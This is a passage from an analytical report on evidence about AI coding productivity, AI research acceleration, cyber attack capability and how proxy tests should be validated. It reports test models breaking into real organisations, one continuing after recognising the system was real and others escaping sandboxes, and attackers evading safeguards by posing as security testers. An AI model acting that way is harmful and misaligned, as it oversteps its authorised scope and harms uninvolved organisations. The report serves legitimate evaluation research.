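The change from a slowdown in 2025 to a doubling in 2026 probably reflects the kind of code as well as better models. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in the company's newer repositories (the stores that hold each project's code), but by a statistically insignificant 12% in those created before 2022. The METR trial had tested mature projects. The company also gave its developers unlimited AI tools and encouraged experiments, so He and colleagues consider their results closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

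### From written code to released software

A larger study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), used data on more than 100,000 people on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from one year earlier. The table shows output after adopting all three generations of tools (autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone) as a multiple of what it would have been without them.

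| Measure of output | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

The gain is 180% when measured by commits and 30% when measured by releases. Longer code explains some of the drop at the top of the table, because 17 times as many lines isn't 17 times as much work. The later drops have several causes.

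**Quality standards.** A coding benchmark usually accepts any solution that passes automatic tests, but a project's maintainers apply further standards. In March METR (2026) reported an experiment with SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-Bench in which OpenAI has since found faulty tasks. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written solutions without knowing whether a human or an AI had written them. To check their strictness, they also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68%.

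After adjusting for that strictness, METR found that maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed the tests. Some had poor style, some broke other code and some didn't fix the problem. But the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments and tries again. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the test score overstates how useful the models are than that they can't write acceptable code.

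It is less clear whether the gap is closing. Across all five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, maintainers' approval rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score. When METR included only models that were the best of their time, the difference fell to 4 points with a standard error of 12, so the gap could be growing or shrinking.

**Review.** Reviewers have to check the extra code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey with 239 valid responses, 77.8% reported more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common.

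The company coped by having humans review a smaller share of pull requests, down from 89% to 68%. The share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. By the end, AI reviewers covered about 84% of pull requests. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is mildly reassuring, although many kinds of fault don't lead to a reversal.

Open-source AI projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and that the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those with traces. But the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it.

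An AI company could remove this bottleneck in the same way, by letting models approve one another's work. Its research would speed up, and its staff would understand less of what the models had built. So if a field study finds a small gain because people still check everything, its result is a poor forecast of the gain at a company that stops checking.

**Coordination.** A release also needs people to decide what to build, fit the parts together and judge when they are ready. Demirer and colleagues model each stage as combining the output of the stage before with human effort. Their formula belongs to a standard family in economics. With equal weights, which are chosen here for simplicity, it can be written as:

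Y = [½X^ρ + ½H^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

X is the work arriving from the earlier stage, H is human effort and Y is the stage's output. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25, so ρ is −3 and the two inputs are very poor substitutes for each other.

If X and H both start at 1 and AI doubles X while people work as before, Y rises to only 1.21. Even if AI makes X unlimited, Y can't exceed 1.26. But if a new tool also doubles H, the amount people get done at this stage, that limit doubles to 2.52. The gain in Y can therefore stay small through several generations of better coding models, then grow quickly once a model helps with the stage that was limiting Y.

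Finished software still needs users. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in three of four large marketplaces and little change in the fourth. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, and a growing share never reached even a modest audience. The new apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. Either way, low usage is weak evidence about whether AI can write software, and it matters even less for an AI company that builds tools for its own researchers. The marketplace data also exclude software that companies write for themselves.

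### Can models do the research itself?

AI research involves both engineering, which computers can often check, and choices about what to study and how to interpret results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) tested both. Kirgis and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the log analysis described earlier, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing time, and the papers' original authors graded the results.

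The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not copy the answers. But an author may undervalue an approach that differs from his own, and two failures are a small sample, enough to rule out only success rates above about 78% by the exact version of the rule of three.

METR tested AI agents on a task with a numerical outcome, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people spent roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1% improvement, though METR considers that figure very uncertain. With up to $10,000 per run, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 produced no improvement that survived checking. The later GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 produced improvements of about 1% and 1.5%.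 At the human rate, $10,000 would buy about 4%. The newer agents were therefore still worse value than people at that budget, although they did better than people at small budgets.

### How fast is Anthropic's research going?

Anthropic's own figures at first suggested rapid automation without a matching acceleration in progress. In September 2026 it reported that, according to ratings by its own models, Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. But its August risk report said the company did not believe its models had reached the threshold of two years' progress in one year.

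The two statements are compatible. If 26% of the work took no human time and the rest took as long as before, the same staff could do 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as much work. A twofold gain would require AI to help substantially with the other 74%.

METR examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks between mid-August and late October. On 5 November it reported that scores on the company's index of benchmark results had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR judged more broadly that progress had roughly doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also concluded that the August report "overall understates the level of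 acceleration".

Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold is still in dispute. METR's Ajeya Cotra thinks it looks that way, according to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But METR attributes only about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the threshold counts AI's contribution alone, a simple calculation gives:

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

That is below 2, but applying the same 80% to the ends of the confidence interval gives 1.4 and 2.4, so the company could be on either side of the line. By the earlier reasoning about precaution, it should probably apply the stricter protections anyway. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said the company would publish its own analysis.

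This data comes from inside a company, but the outcome it measures is a set of test scores. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's own warnings that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful.

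Other measures of speed at Anthropic vary widely. In informal polls, employees using the best internal model put their own productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, and its 2025 trial is a good reason to agree. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, instead uses Anthropic's report that staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. He calculates that if each line is worth as much as before, coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree. The assumption that each line is worth as much seems to be the weak point, since in the GitHub data 17 times as many lines came with only 1.3 times as many releases.

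Naam, by contrast, uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that models there handle much shorter tasks in real research than METR's chart implies. The length of task that models at OpenAI could do at an 80% success rate also grew much more slowly between June and October than popular forecasts predict. Anthropic has not released comparable data.

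Naam's figures and the failed research projects don't contradict a twofold acceleration, because they concern what models can do alone. At Anthropic, people still run the research and use models mainly as assistants, so a model may save them a great deal of time even if it can't choose a good research question.

### How long a null result stays valid

METR's first developer trial ended in June 2025. If time horizons double every four months, they were about four times as long by February 2026, when METR reported the second trial, and about 16 times as long by October 2026. The first trial correctly measured a slowdown among experienced developers using the tools of spring 2025, but it is a poor basis for estimating what they would gain today.

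Some of an old null result's weight can carry over to a new model. Let L be its likelihood ratio for the model that the researchers tested. Let q be the chance that, if the new model has the ability, the old one already had it. Assuming that models don't lose abilities, the ratio for the new model is roughly:

q × L + (1 − q)

A strong null result with L = 0.1 lowers a starting probability of 50% to 9% for the tested model. For a close successor with q = 0.9, the ratio is 0.19 and the probability falls to 16%. If q is 0.5, the ratio is 0.55 and the probability falls to 35%. If q is 0.2, the probability falls only to 45%.

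This doesn't set a fixed date after which the old field evidence stops applying, because q depends on why the old model failed to help. If the obstacle was unreliable code, a few months of progress may remove it, as the change among METR's returning developers suggests. Likewise, one generation of agents achieved nothing on the speedrun, and a later one made small but real gains. Limited human review or a shortage of users can persist through several new models, but a company can remove the limit on review by changing its rules.

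Weak judgement about research may be the most durable obstacle, since developers find it hard to train a model on work that nobody can mark automatically. The evidence for it is still thin and comes mainly from two research projects and a few METR tasks.

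## Cyber attack: simulated networks and intrusions into real ones

In cyber security, the central capability claim is that a model can break into an organisation's network without a skilled person directing each step. There was very little public field evidence for this in early 2025. By the end of 2026, models had broken into real companies during tests, and criminals were using AI frameworks to attack organisations in many countries. We can now assess how much the earlier lack of evidence should have counted against the claim.

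### A simulated company network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network. The model starts with network access and has to take data from a protected internal database. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the attack has 32 steps in nine milestones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that the attack would take people 20 hours.

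In results published in April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of its 10 runs. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens, and performance was still improving at that limit.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 runs. That gain is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks, because if the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still do better by at least this much about 18% of the time. But the newer version also finished 3 of 10 runs on Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had completed before. The older version had failed there because it got stuck in the office part of the network, so its failure was little evidence of whether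 it could attack industrial equipment.

A model must be very reliable at each step to complete a chain of 32. If the steps were independent and equally hard, a model that finished 30% of its runs would succeed at about 96.3% of steps, and one that finished 60% would succeed at about 98.4%. Real steps differ in difficulty, but the calculation shows how a small gain in per-step reliability can double the number of completed attacks.

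### A harder network with no planted route

The designers of The Last Ones built the network with a route to the target, so persistence will eventually work, as in any capture-the-flag exercise. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated research company with stronger security and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported in December that two OpenAI models had solved it.

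| Model | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 16 of 32 steps on average, no finished run |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 runs |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 runs at first, later 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 runs |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 runs |
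| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | Failed every attempt |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 runs |

Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78% under the same conditions. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

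The models had an easier start than AISI intended because a mistake in the network's configuration let them reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The result therefore applies to an attacker who is already inside the network. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI plans to test future models from two positions, one outside the network and one inside.

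Another outside test of GPT-6 Astra was less alarming. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that builds cyber evaluations, found that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. The two results may not conflict, since Irregular's hardest targets could be harder than Zero Energy, which AISI's mistake made easier.

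The difference matters because OpenAI's threshold for Critical, its highest cyber level, specifies hardened targets. A model meets it if it can carry out novel attacks on such targets from start to finish when given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy comes close to testing this, but only on one simulated network with nobody defending it.

### The missing defenders

The Last Ones had no defenders or defensive software, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded in April only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers but still no security team to respond. One of the usual Windows protections was off for technical reasons, and the network was small, with no cloud services or real users.

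A simple calculation shows how much a security team might matter. Suppose a model would finish 60% of its attacks if nobody interfered, and at each of the 32 steps there is a chance d that defenders notice and stop it. The attack then succeeds with probability:

0.6 × (1 − d)³²

This comes to 31% if d is 2%, 12% if d is 5%, and 2% if d is 10%. So a range without defenders can rank models fairly well but overstate, by several times, how often they would succeed against a network that people are watching.

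Avoiding detection also seems to be the skill that has improved least. In Irregular's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51% at evasion and GPT-6 Astra scored 52%, while scores for finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85% to 100%. But defenders must act in time as well as notice an intrusion. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that some AI-driven intrusions set off plenty of alarms but gained privileged access in under three hours, which is too fast for a team that reads its alerts the next morning to prevent.

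In an experiment closer to real conditions, UK AISI ran several frontier models against a staging copy of its own systems, with the same defences and detection as the live version. Every model found at least one flaw worth fixing. Finding a flaw is only part of an attack, but these flaws were in a working organisation's systems, and nobody had planted them for a test.

### The field record up to late 2025

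For several years, officials described AI as a modest help to attackers. In FedScoop's *AI fuels rise in attacks from 'unsophisticated threat actors'* (2024), Cynthia Kaiser of the FBI said some adversaries were becoming "at least mildly better" because AI helped them write simple scripts, find coding errors and polish deceptive emails. She thought AI could bring a beginner to an intermediate level. Her account was some evidence that AI helped attackers, but not that a model could carry out an attack itself.

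In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign it had detected in September. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations. According to Fox News' *Chinese hackers turned AI tools into an automated attack machine*, investigators estimated that the model did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in for a handful of major decisions. The attackers got past the model's safeguards partly by presenting the work as authorised security testing.

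Only a small number of the attempted intrusions succeeded, and the model sometimes invented credentials or mistook public information for secrets. The 80–90% figure is Anthropic's estimate from its own investigation. Even if it is accurate, it measures the model's share of the work, not how much the model helped the attackers. A state-sponsored group might have broken into the same organisations without AI, though more slowly or with more staff. The campaign is therefore strong evidence that a model could do much of the work in a real intrusion, but it does little to show that the intrusions depended on the model.

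### Tests that reached real organisations

The clearest evidence that models could break into real systems came from accidents. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models under test had reached Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. In six, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Four of the six affected the same organisation, so Anthropic counted three incidents, the earliest in April.

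In each incident, the model was attempting a capture-the-flag exercise. It had been told that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models used basic techniques against basic weaknesses. In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 accessed several hundred rows of a company's production data, and it continued in all four runs after recognising that the system was real. In another, malicious code from Claude Mythos 5 ran on 15 outside systems. An internal research model broke into its target but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

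Later searches found few additional cases. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* reports four in all, all in evaluations by the same outside partner, Irregular. SC Media reports that OpenAI had a similar case with Irregular, which traced its customers' incidents to the same fault in one evaluation scenario. In the Hugging Face intrusion, by contrast, OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown flaw to get out of their test environment.

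These cases show that models can break into some real organisations from outside without a person guiding them. The models in The Last Ones started with access to the network, so in that respect the simulation was less demanding than the real cases.

The review's rate of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, measures how often a test went wrong, not how often an attack would succeed. Most of the 141,006 runs gave the model no reason to attack anything outside the exercise. Estimating the success rate would require a count of serious attempts on real systems, including the failed ones.

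The cases also don't show how often ordinary use would lead to a break-in. The models had instructions to attack and ran without the classifiers and monitoring that accompany Anthropic's released models. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. The incidents weren't independent either, because a single fault at one company led to most of them.

### How little the silence had meant

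At least one break-in by these test models happened as early as April 2026, but no company had reported one before late July. Until then, a sceptic could have pointed to the lack of reports. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything.

Two cases are a tiny sample, but they are still strong evidence against the assumption that victims notice nearly all such intrusions. If victims noticed 90% of them, the chance that both would miss theirs is 1%. If they noticed 10%, it is 81%. The two misses therefore favour a 10% rate over a 90% rate by 81 to 1, but over a 50% rate by only about 3 to 1, so someone who already expected victims to miss half of all intrusions has less reason to change their estimate.

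The chance that extra intrusions go unrecorded depends heavily on the share that victims notice. By the earlier formula, the chance that ten extra intrusions would all go unnoticed is about 1 in 8,000 if victims notice 90% of intrusions, but 37% if they notice 10%.

The organisations in these incidents are probably worse than average at noticing intruders, because a company with weak passwords is likely to have weak monitoring too. A lack of reported intrusions at banks or defence contractors may therefore be better evidence that none occurred than a lack of reports from small businesses. But current models are most likely to succeed against weakly defended companies.

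Perhaps more strikingly, neither Anthropic nor its partner knew of the incidents for months, even though Anthropic had complete transcripts of every run, which are far better evidence than any victim had. Nobody had searched the transcripts. Once Anthropic started looking, it found all three incidents by the next day.

Disclosure was slow in the other cases as well. Anthropic detected the espionage campaign in mid-September 2025 and reported it in November. Criminals were using an attack framework called ARTEX by August 2026, and the FBI issued its warning on 13 November. A lack of reported cases in the latest quarter should therefore count as very little evidence against AI capabilities.

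### Did the proxy tests predict this?

A fair check of whether the proxy tests were right and the sceptics wrong has to start with what people predicted before they knew the outcome.

In April, AISI cautiously concluded that Mythos Preview could attack weakly defended systems, and declined to say whether it could attack well-defended ones. Anthropic's disclosure three months later fits that conclusion, because the organisations broken into had basic weaknesses. Concluding from "first model to take over a simulated company" that no company was safe would have gone well beyond the evidence.

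AISI's forecasts of test scores were repeatedly too low. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and AISI reported that the next two leading models substantially exceeded both trends. It also predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. These misses show that capability grew faster than specialists expected, but they don't measure how well the scores predict damage.

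Forecasts of damage were rarer and much vaguer. In May 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said AI would make attacks more frequent, more effective and harder to detect by 2027, according to Data Centre & Network News' *AI set to supercharge cyber threats by 2027*. Events seem to fit this forecast, but it gave no numbers, so it is hard to see what would have proved it wrong. In November 2026 the agency made a forecast that is easier to check, saying AI-powered malware was highly likely to feature in a ransomware attack on critical UK infrastructure by 2028.

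### Soft targets and cheap models

The criminal attacks recorded in late 2026 resemble the simpler range more than the harder one. ARTEX is free software that connects AI models to ordinary hacking tools and lets them plan and run much of an attack. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, attackers using tools like it exploited easy weaknesses such as default passwords and misconfigured systems. These attacks did not require the original research that AISI observed in Zero Energy.

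The FBI says ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise carry out complex attacks. The NCSC says the tools gave attackers no capability that ordinary criminals lacked, but changed the speed, persistence and cost of attacks, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. Both could be right, because a novice who can now do what an ordinary criminal already could has received uplift, even though the attack itself is not new.

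The FBI found that cheap Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, were the most common in attackers' copies of ARTEX, partly because they showed no visible guardrails when users described the work as security testing. These were not the models with the highest scores. ARTEX appeared in July 2026 and attackers were using it by August, which suggests that a lack of convenient software had held them back at least as much as the lack of a more capable model.

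A range score for the best model may therefore be most useful as an early warning about cheaper models. Peter Haigh of the NCSC, citing AISI, told organisations that models with published weights trail the best models by four to six months and would probably match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. The criminal campaigns grew rapidly between August and October 2026, four to six months after Mythos Preview's first success in April. The timing could easily be a coincidence. UK AISI had cautioned that its estimate of the gap did not predict whether open models would repeat Mythos Preview's jump, and many of the weaknesses in these campaigns were simple enough for older models to find.

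### Has recorded harm risen?

Reports of AI-assisted crime have increased. The NCSC saw a marked rise from September 2026, and some of the incidents compromised systems or took services offline. In South Korea, attackers stole personal data on about 67,000 people from financial institutions. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* reports that South Korean police arrested seven suspects over attacks on more than 90 organisations, and that most of the attacks involved ARTEX.

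Some of the larger numbers don't count successful intrusions. Several reports linked ARTEX to more than 2,250 customers of a cloud backup service. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* points out that this is the number of organisations whose accounts the attackers tried to enter. The security company Huntress identified at least 162 that they compromised, or about 7%. In another campaign, a Chinese espionage group targeted more than 200 organisations and compromised at least nine, or about 4.5%. Researchers also found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, but nobody knows how many belonged to criminals.

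A field success rate of around 5% is consistent with a score of 60% on a range, because the range begins after the attacker has gained access. If an attacker got into 8% of targets and completed 60% of those attacks, the overall success rate would be 0.08 × 0.6, or 4.8%. These figures are only illustrative, since most ARTEX users had weaker models than those at the top of AISI's table. Someone who attacks thousands of organisations at almost no cost can still do a great deal of damage with a 5% success rate.

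It is harder to say whether cybercrime as a whole has risen because of AI. Attackers may have switched to AI for break-ins they would have attempted anyway, and defenders may have become better at recognising AI. Either would raise the recorded number of AI-assisted attacks without raising the total. It can also be unclear whether an attack used AI. When a cyber attack disrupted the UK's Department for Work and Pensions in November 2026, the prime minister said AI tools appeared to have enabled it, but investigators had not finished their work and the government had not named any tools.

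The best British totals end just before the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, which began in September 2026. According to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to 31 August 2026. It gave support in 337 cases, and 80 were nationally significant. If the counting rules stay the same and incidents are independent, next year's number of nationally significant cases would have to reach about 107 before chance became an unlikely explanation for the increase. Even then, the total alone couldn't separate the effect of AI from that of more activity by hostile states.

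## What a proxy test protocol should have to show before it is accepted

Evaluators learned something about real intrusions from AISI's cyber ranges, but they learned much less from virology scores about how novices perform in the laboratory. In both fields, they found out how good the proxy was only after people had begun to rely on it. A regulator could instead refuse to rely on a test until its designers had justified its protocol (the written procedure for running the test, scoring it and interpreting the result).

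Few existing requirements of this kind have legal force. The EU's AI Act is binding on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) explains how a developer can meet the Act's safety duties, but it is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may also comply in other ways, and the European Commission will start enforcement on 2 August 2026.

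Most other texts only give advice. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) is about how readily a model causes harm rather than what it can do, so its recommendations apply to capability tests only by analogy. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* collects practices common among the industry group's members. STREAM, a voluntary standard from 2025, covers what developers should disclose about chemical and biological tests. Guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, is also voluntary.

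NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, advises outside evaluators on running existing automated tests. This advice is useful, but an evaluator could run a test flawlessly and report every detail even if its scores don't predict how an AI system performs in the field.

### A claim and a path to harm

A protocol should name the claim it bears on, the kind of person who would use the model, and the steps between a pass and the harm. *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, by Bean, Hafner and colleagues, describes their review of more than 400 AI benchmarks, in which about half of the papers did not clearly define what they meant to measure. If two careful readers disagree about what a pass would mean, a protocol may have the same fault.

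*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that regulators should make developers publish the assumptions behind their tests and have outside experts review them. One assumption is that a model that fails the proxy cannot do the dangerous task. That holds only if the proxy is a necessary step in the task.

That condition is right for a test used to clear models, but a test used to raise alarms needs something closer to the reverse, which is that most models that pass it can do the dangerous task. In the 2025 laboratory trial, growing cells met only the first condition. Nobody could complete the core sequence without growing cells, but of the 53 people with access to models who grew them, only four completed the sequence. Even as a test for clearing people, growing cells would fail if an attacker could pay someone else to do it.

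The Code requires developers to write "systemic risk scenarios" for each risk they identify, but lets them judge how many scenarios are appropriate and how detailed to make them. Barnett and Thiergart would go much further and stop development if a developer could not justify its assumptions. They also think nobody can yet justify some of these assumptions for models acting on their own, which may find routes to harm that people would not consider. Their rule would therefore probably stop much of today's development, regardless of test scores.

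### Evidence that scores predict other results

Vaccaro and colleagues propose a numerical bar for predictive validity. Before anyone extends a proxy to a dangerous task, it should predict results on similar harmless tasks with an out-of-sample R² above 0.25. R² compares the errors of a prediction with the errors of always guessing the average:

R² = 1 − Σ(actual − predicted)² / Σ(actual − average)²

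Perfect predictions score 1, and predictions no better than guessing the average score 0. "Out-of-sample" means researchers check the prediction on tasks they did not use to develop it.

To decide which tasks are similar, experts would rate each one on features such as the expertise, tools and materials it needs. Researchers would then measure uplift on pairs of tasks and check whether a large uplift on one goes with a large uplift on the other. Applying the results to the dangerous task would still be speculative, because nobody measures uplift on that task itself.

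In Vaccaro and colleagues' worked example, the proxy task is designing a protocol for a harmless protein, and the target task is planning how to acquire dual-use biological materials. The tasks are rated similarly for knowledge and resources but very differently for risk. On detectability, for instance, the proxy scores 0.9 and the target 0.3. Their overall similarity is still 0.78, which a formula converts into an 88% chance that the proxy is valid. With the same constants, the formula would give a proxy with zero similarity a 68% chance. The constants are only illustrative, so real data would have to show that similarity affects validity more than this.

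The appendix also sets a lower standard than the main text. It recommends a minimum correlation of 0.25, an R² of only about 0.06.

To see what these bars would mean for a decision, suppose that test scores and real ability both follow bell curves. Count a model as having the ability if it is above average in real ability, and as passing if it scores above average on the test. With a correlation of r, the probability that a model that passes has the ability is:

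1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

The last column of the table gives the score, in standard deviations below average, at which the probability of the ability falls to 2%, the threshold from the earlier example about safeguards.

| R² | Correlation | Probability after a pass | Probability after a fail | Distance below average needed for 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.25 | 58% | 42% | 8.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 67% | 33% | 3.6 |
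| 0.50 | 0.71 | 75% | 25% | 2.1 |
| 0.75 | 0.87 | 83% | 17% | 1.2 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 90% | 10% | 0.7 |

At an R² of 0.25, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 2, which is enough to help choose which models to put through an expensive trial. That R² is far too low for clearing models, because a model would have to score 3.6 standard deviations below average to be cleared, and fewer than one in 5,000 would. At an R² of 0.75, the test could clear about one model in eight.

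A high R² can also be misleading. Newer models do better on almost everything, so across several years of models nearly any test will predict nearly any other. It would be better to require that the proxy predict more than a model's release date or general ability already does. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation was tested against a baseline of this kind, and its forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that nothing had changed.

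Proving that a protocol meets even the low bar would take many pairs of tasks. With nine pairs and an observed correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.25 to 0.87. At the same observed correlation, it takes about 48 pairs to show that the true correlation is above 0.25. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine published uplift evaluations. Four of them give no uplift figure, and data are available for only one.

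The Code comes closest to this requirement in its measure on safety margins, which must allow for the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A developer can't do that properly without a record of how past tests turned out, but the measure sets no minimum accuracy for those tests.

### How toxicologists accept a new test

Toxicologists have a working system for accepting proxy tests, because regulators want to replace experiments on animals with tests on cells. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) set it out in Guidance Document 34 (2005), which defines validation as establishing that a test is reliable and relevant for a defined purpose. A reliable test gives the same results when the same laboratory repeats it and when other laboratories run it. A relevant test gives results that bear on the effect regulators care about.

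The designers write down the test's purpose, the biological reason it should work and a detailed protocol. Several laboratories then test reference chemicals whose effects are already known. The chemicals are coded so that staff can't identify them. The organisers compare the results between laboratories and with the known effects, and independent experts review the data before regulators decide. Once the OECD adopts a test guideline, member countries generally accept one another's results from it, so a bad decision would affect many countries.

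Before toxicologists accept a new version of the skin irritation test on reconstructed human skin, it has to identify at least 80% of the irritants in a set of 20 reference chemicals and at least 70% of the non-irritants. Laboratories also have to agree with one another on at least 80% of the chemicals. A test that only just met the accuracy requirements would have a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, for a positive result. If the probability that a chemical is an irritant was 50% before the test, a positive result would raise it to 73% and a negative one would lower it to 22%. These figures are close to the table's row for an R² of 0.5, so the toxicologists' standard is well above an R² of 0.25.

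Missing one irritant in five may be tolerable when the harm is a rash, but the same miss rate would not be tolerable for a weapon. The system's procedure is therefore a better model than its pass mark. The system also depends on two advantages that AI evaluators lack: decades of earlier data on what the reference chemicals do, and the fact that a chemical can't learn the test.

### Reference models

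The closest equivalent in AI would be a set of reference models, some that have the ability and some that don't. Evaluators would run the test on them without knowing which was which. The models that lack the ability should include strong ones that are missing only one crucial skill.

When nobody can safely confirm that a model has a dangerous ability, evaluators can still test part of the protocol on a harmless skill. One team could train a model to hide the skill, and another could use the protocol to try to bring it out. Success would not prove that the protocol works for weapons, but failure would show that its elicitation is too weak.

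The Code lists "model organisms", models that researchers give a trait in order to study it, among its examples of evaluation methods. It also requires developers to compare scores with human baselines where applicable. Human baselines are useful but can't replace reference models, because virologists also have bench skills that the virology test doesn't measure. A model with the same score might have none of those skills.

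### Adequate elicitation

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), an appendix to the Code requires at least state-of-the-art elicitation. Evaluators must match the resources of people who might misuse the model and the way the developer expects people to use it. That may mean changing the computing budget, adding tools or training the model further.

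A much higher score from another team testing the same model is a clear sign of poor elicitation. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) gives an example from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one subset, Anthropic measured 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for Sonnet 3.7, but METR had already measured 0.51 for Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic said the scores were not directly comparable, but the difference between the two teams' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the difference between Anthropic's scores for the two models.

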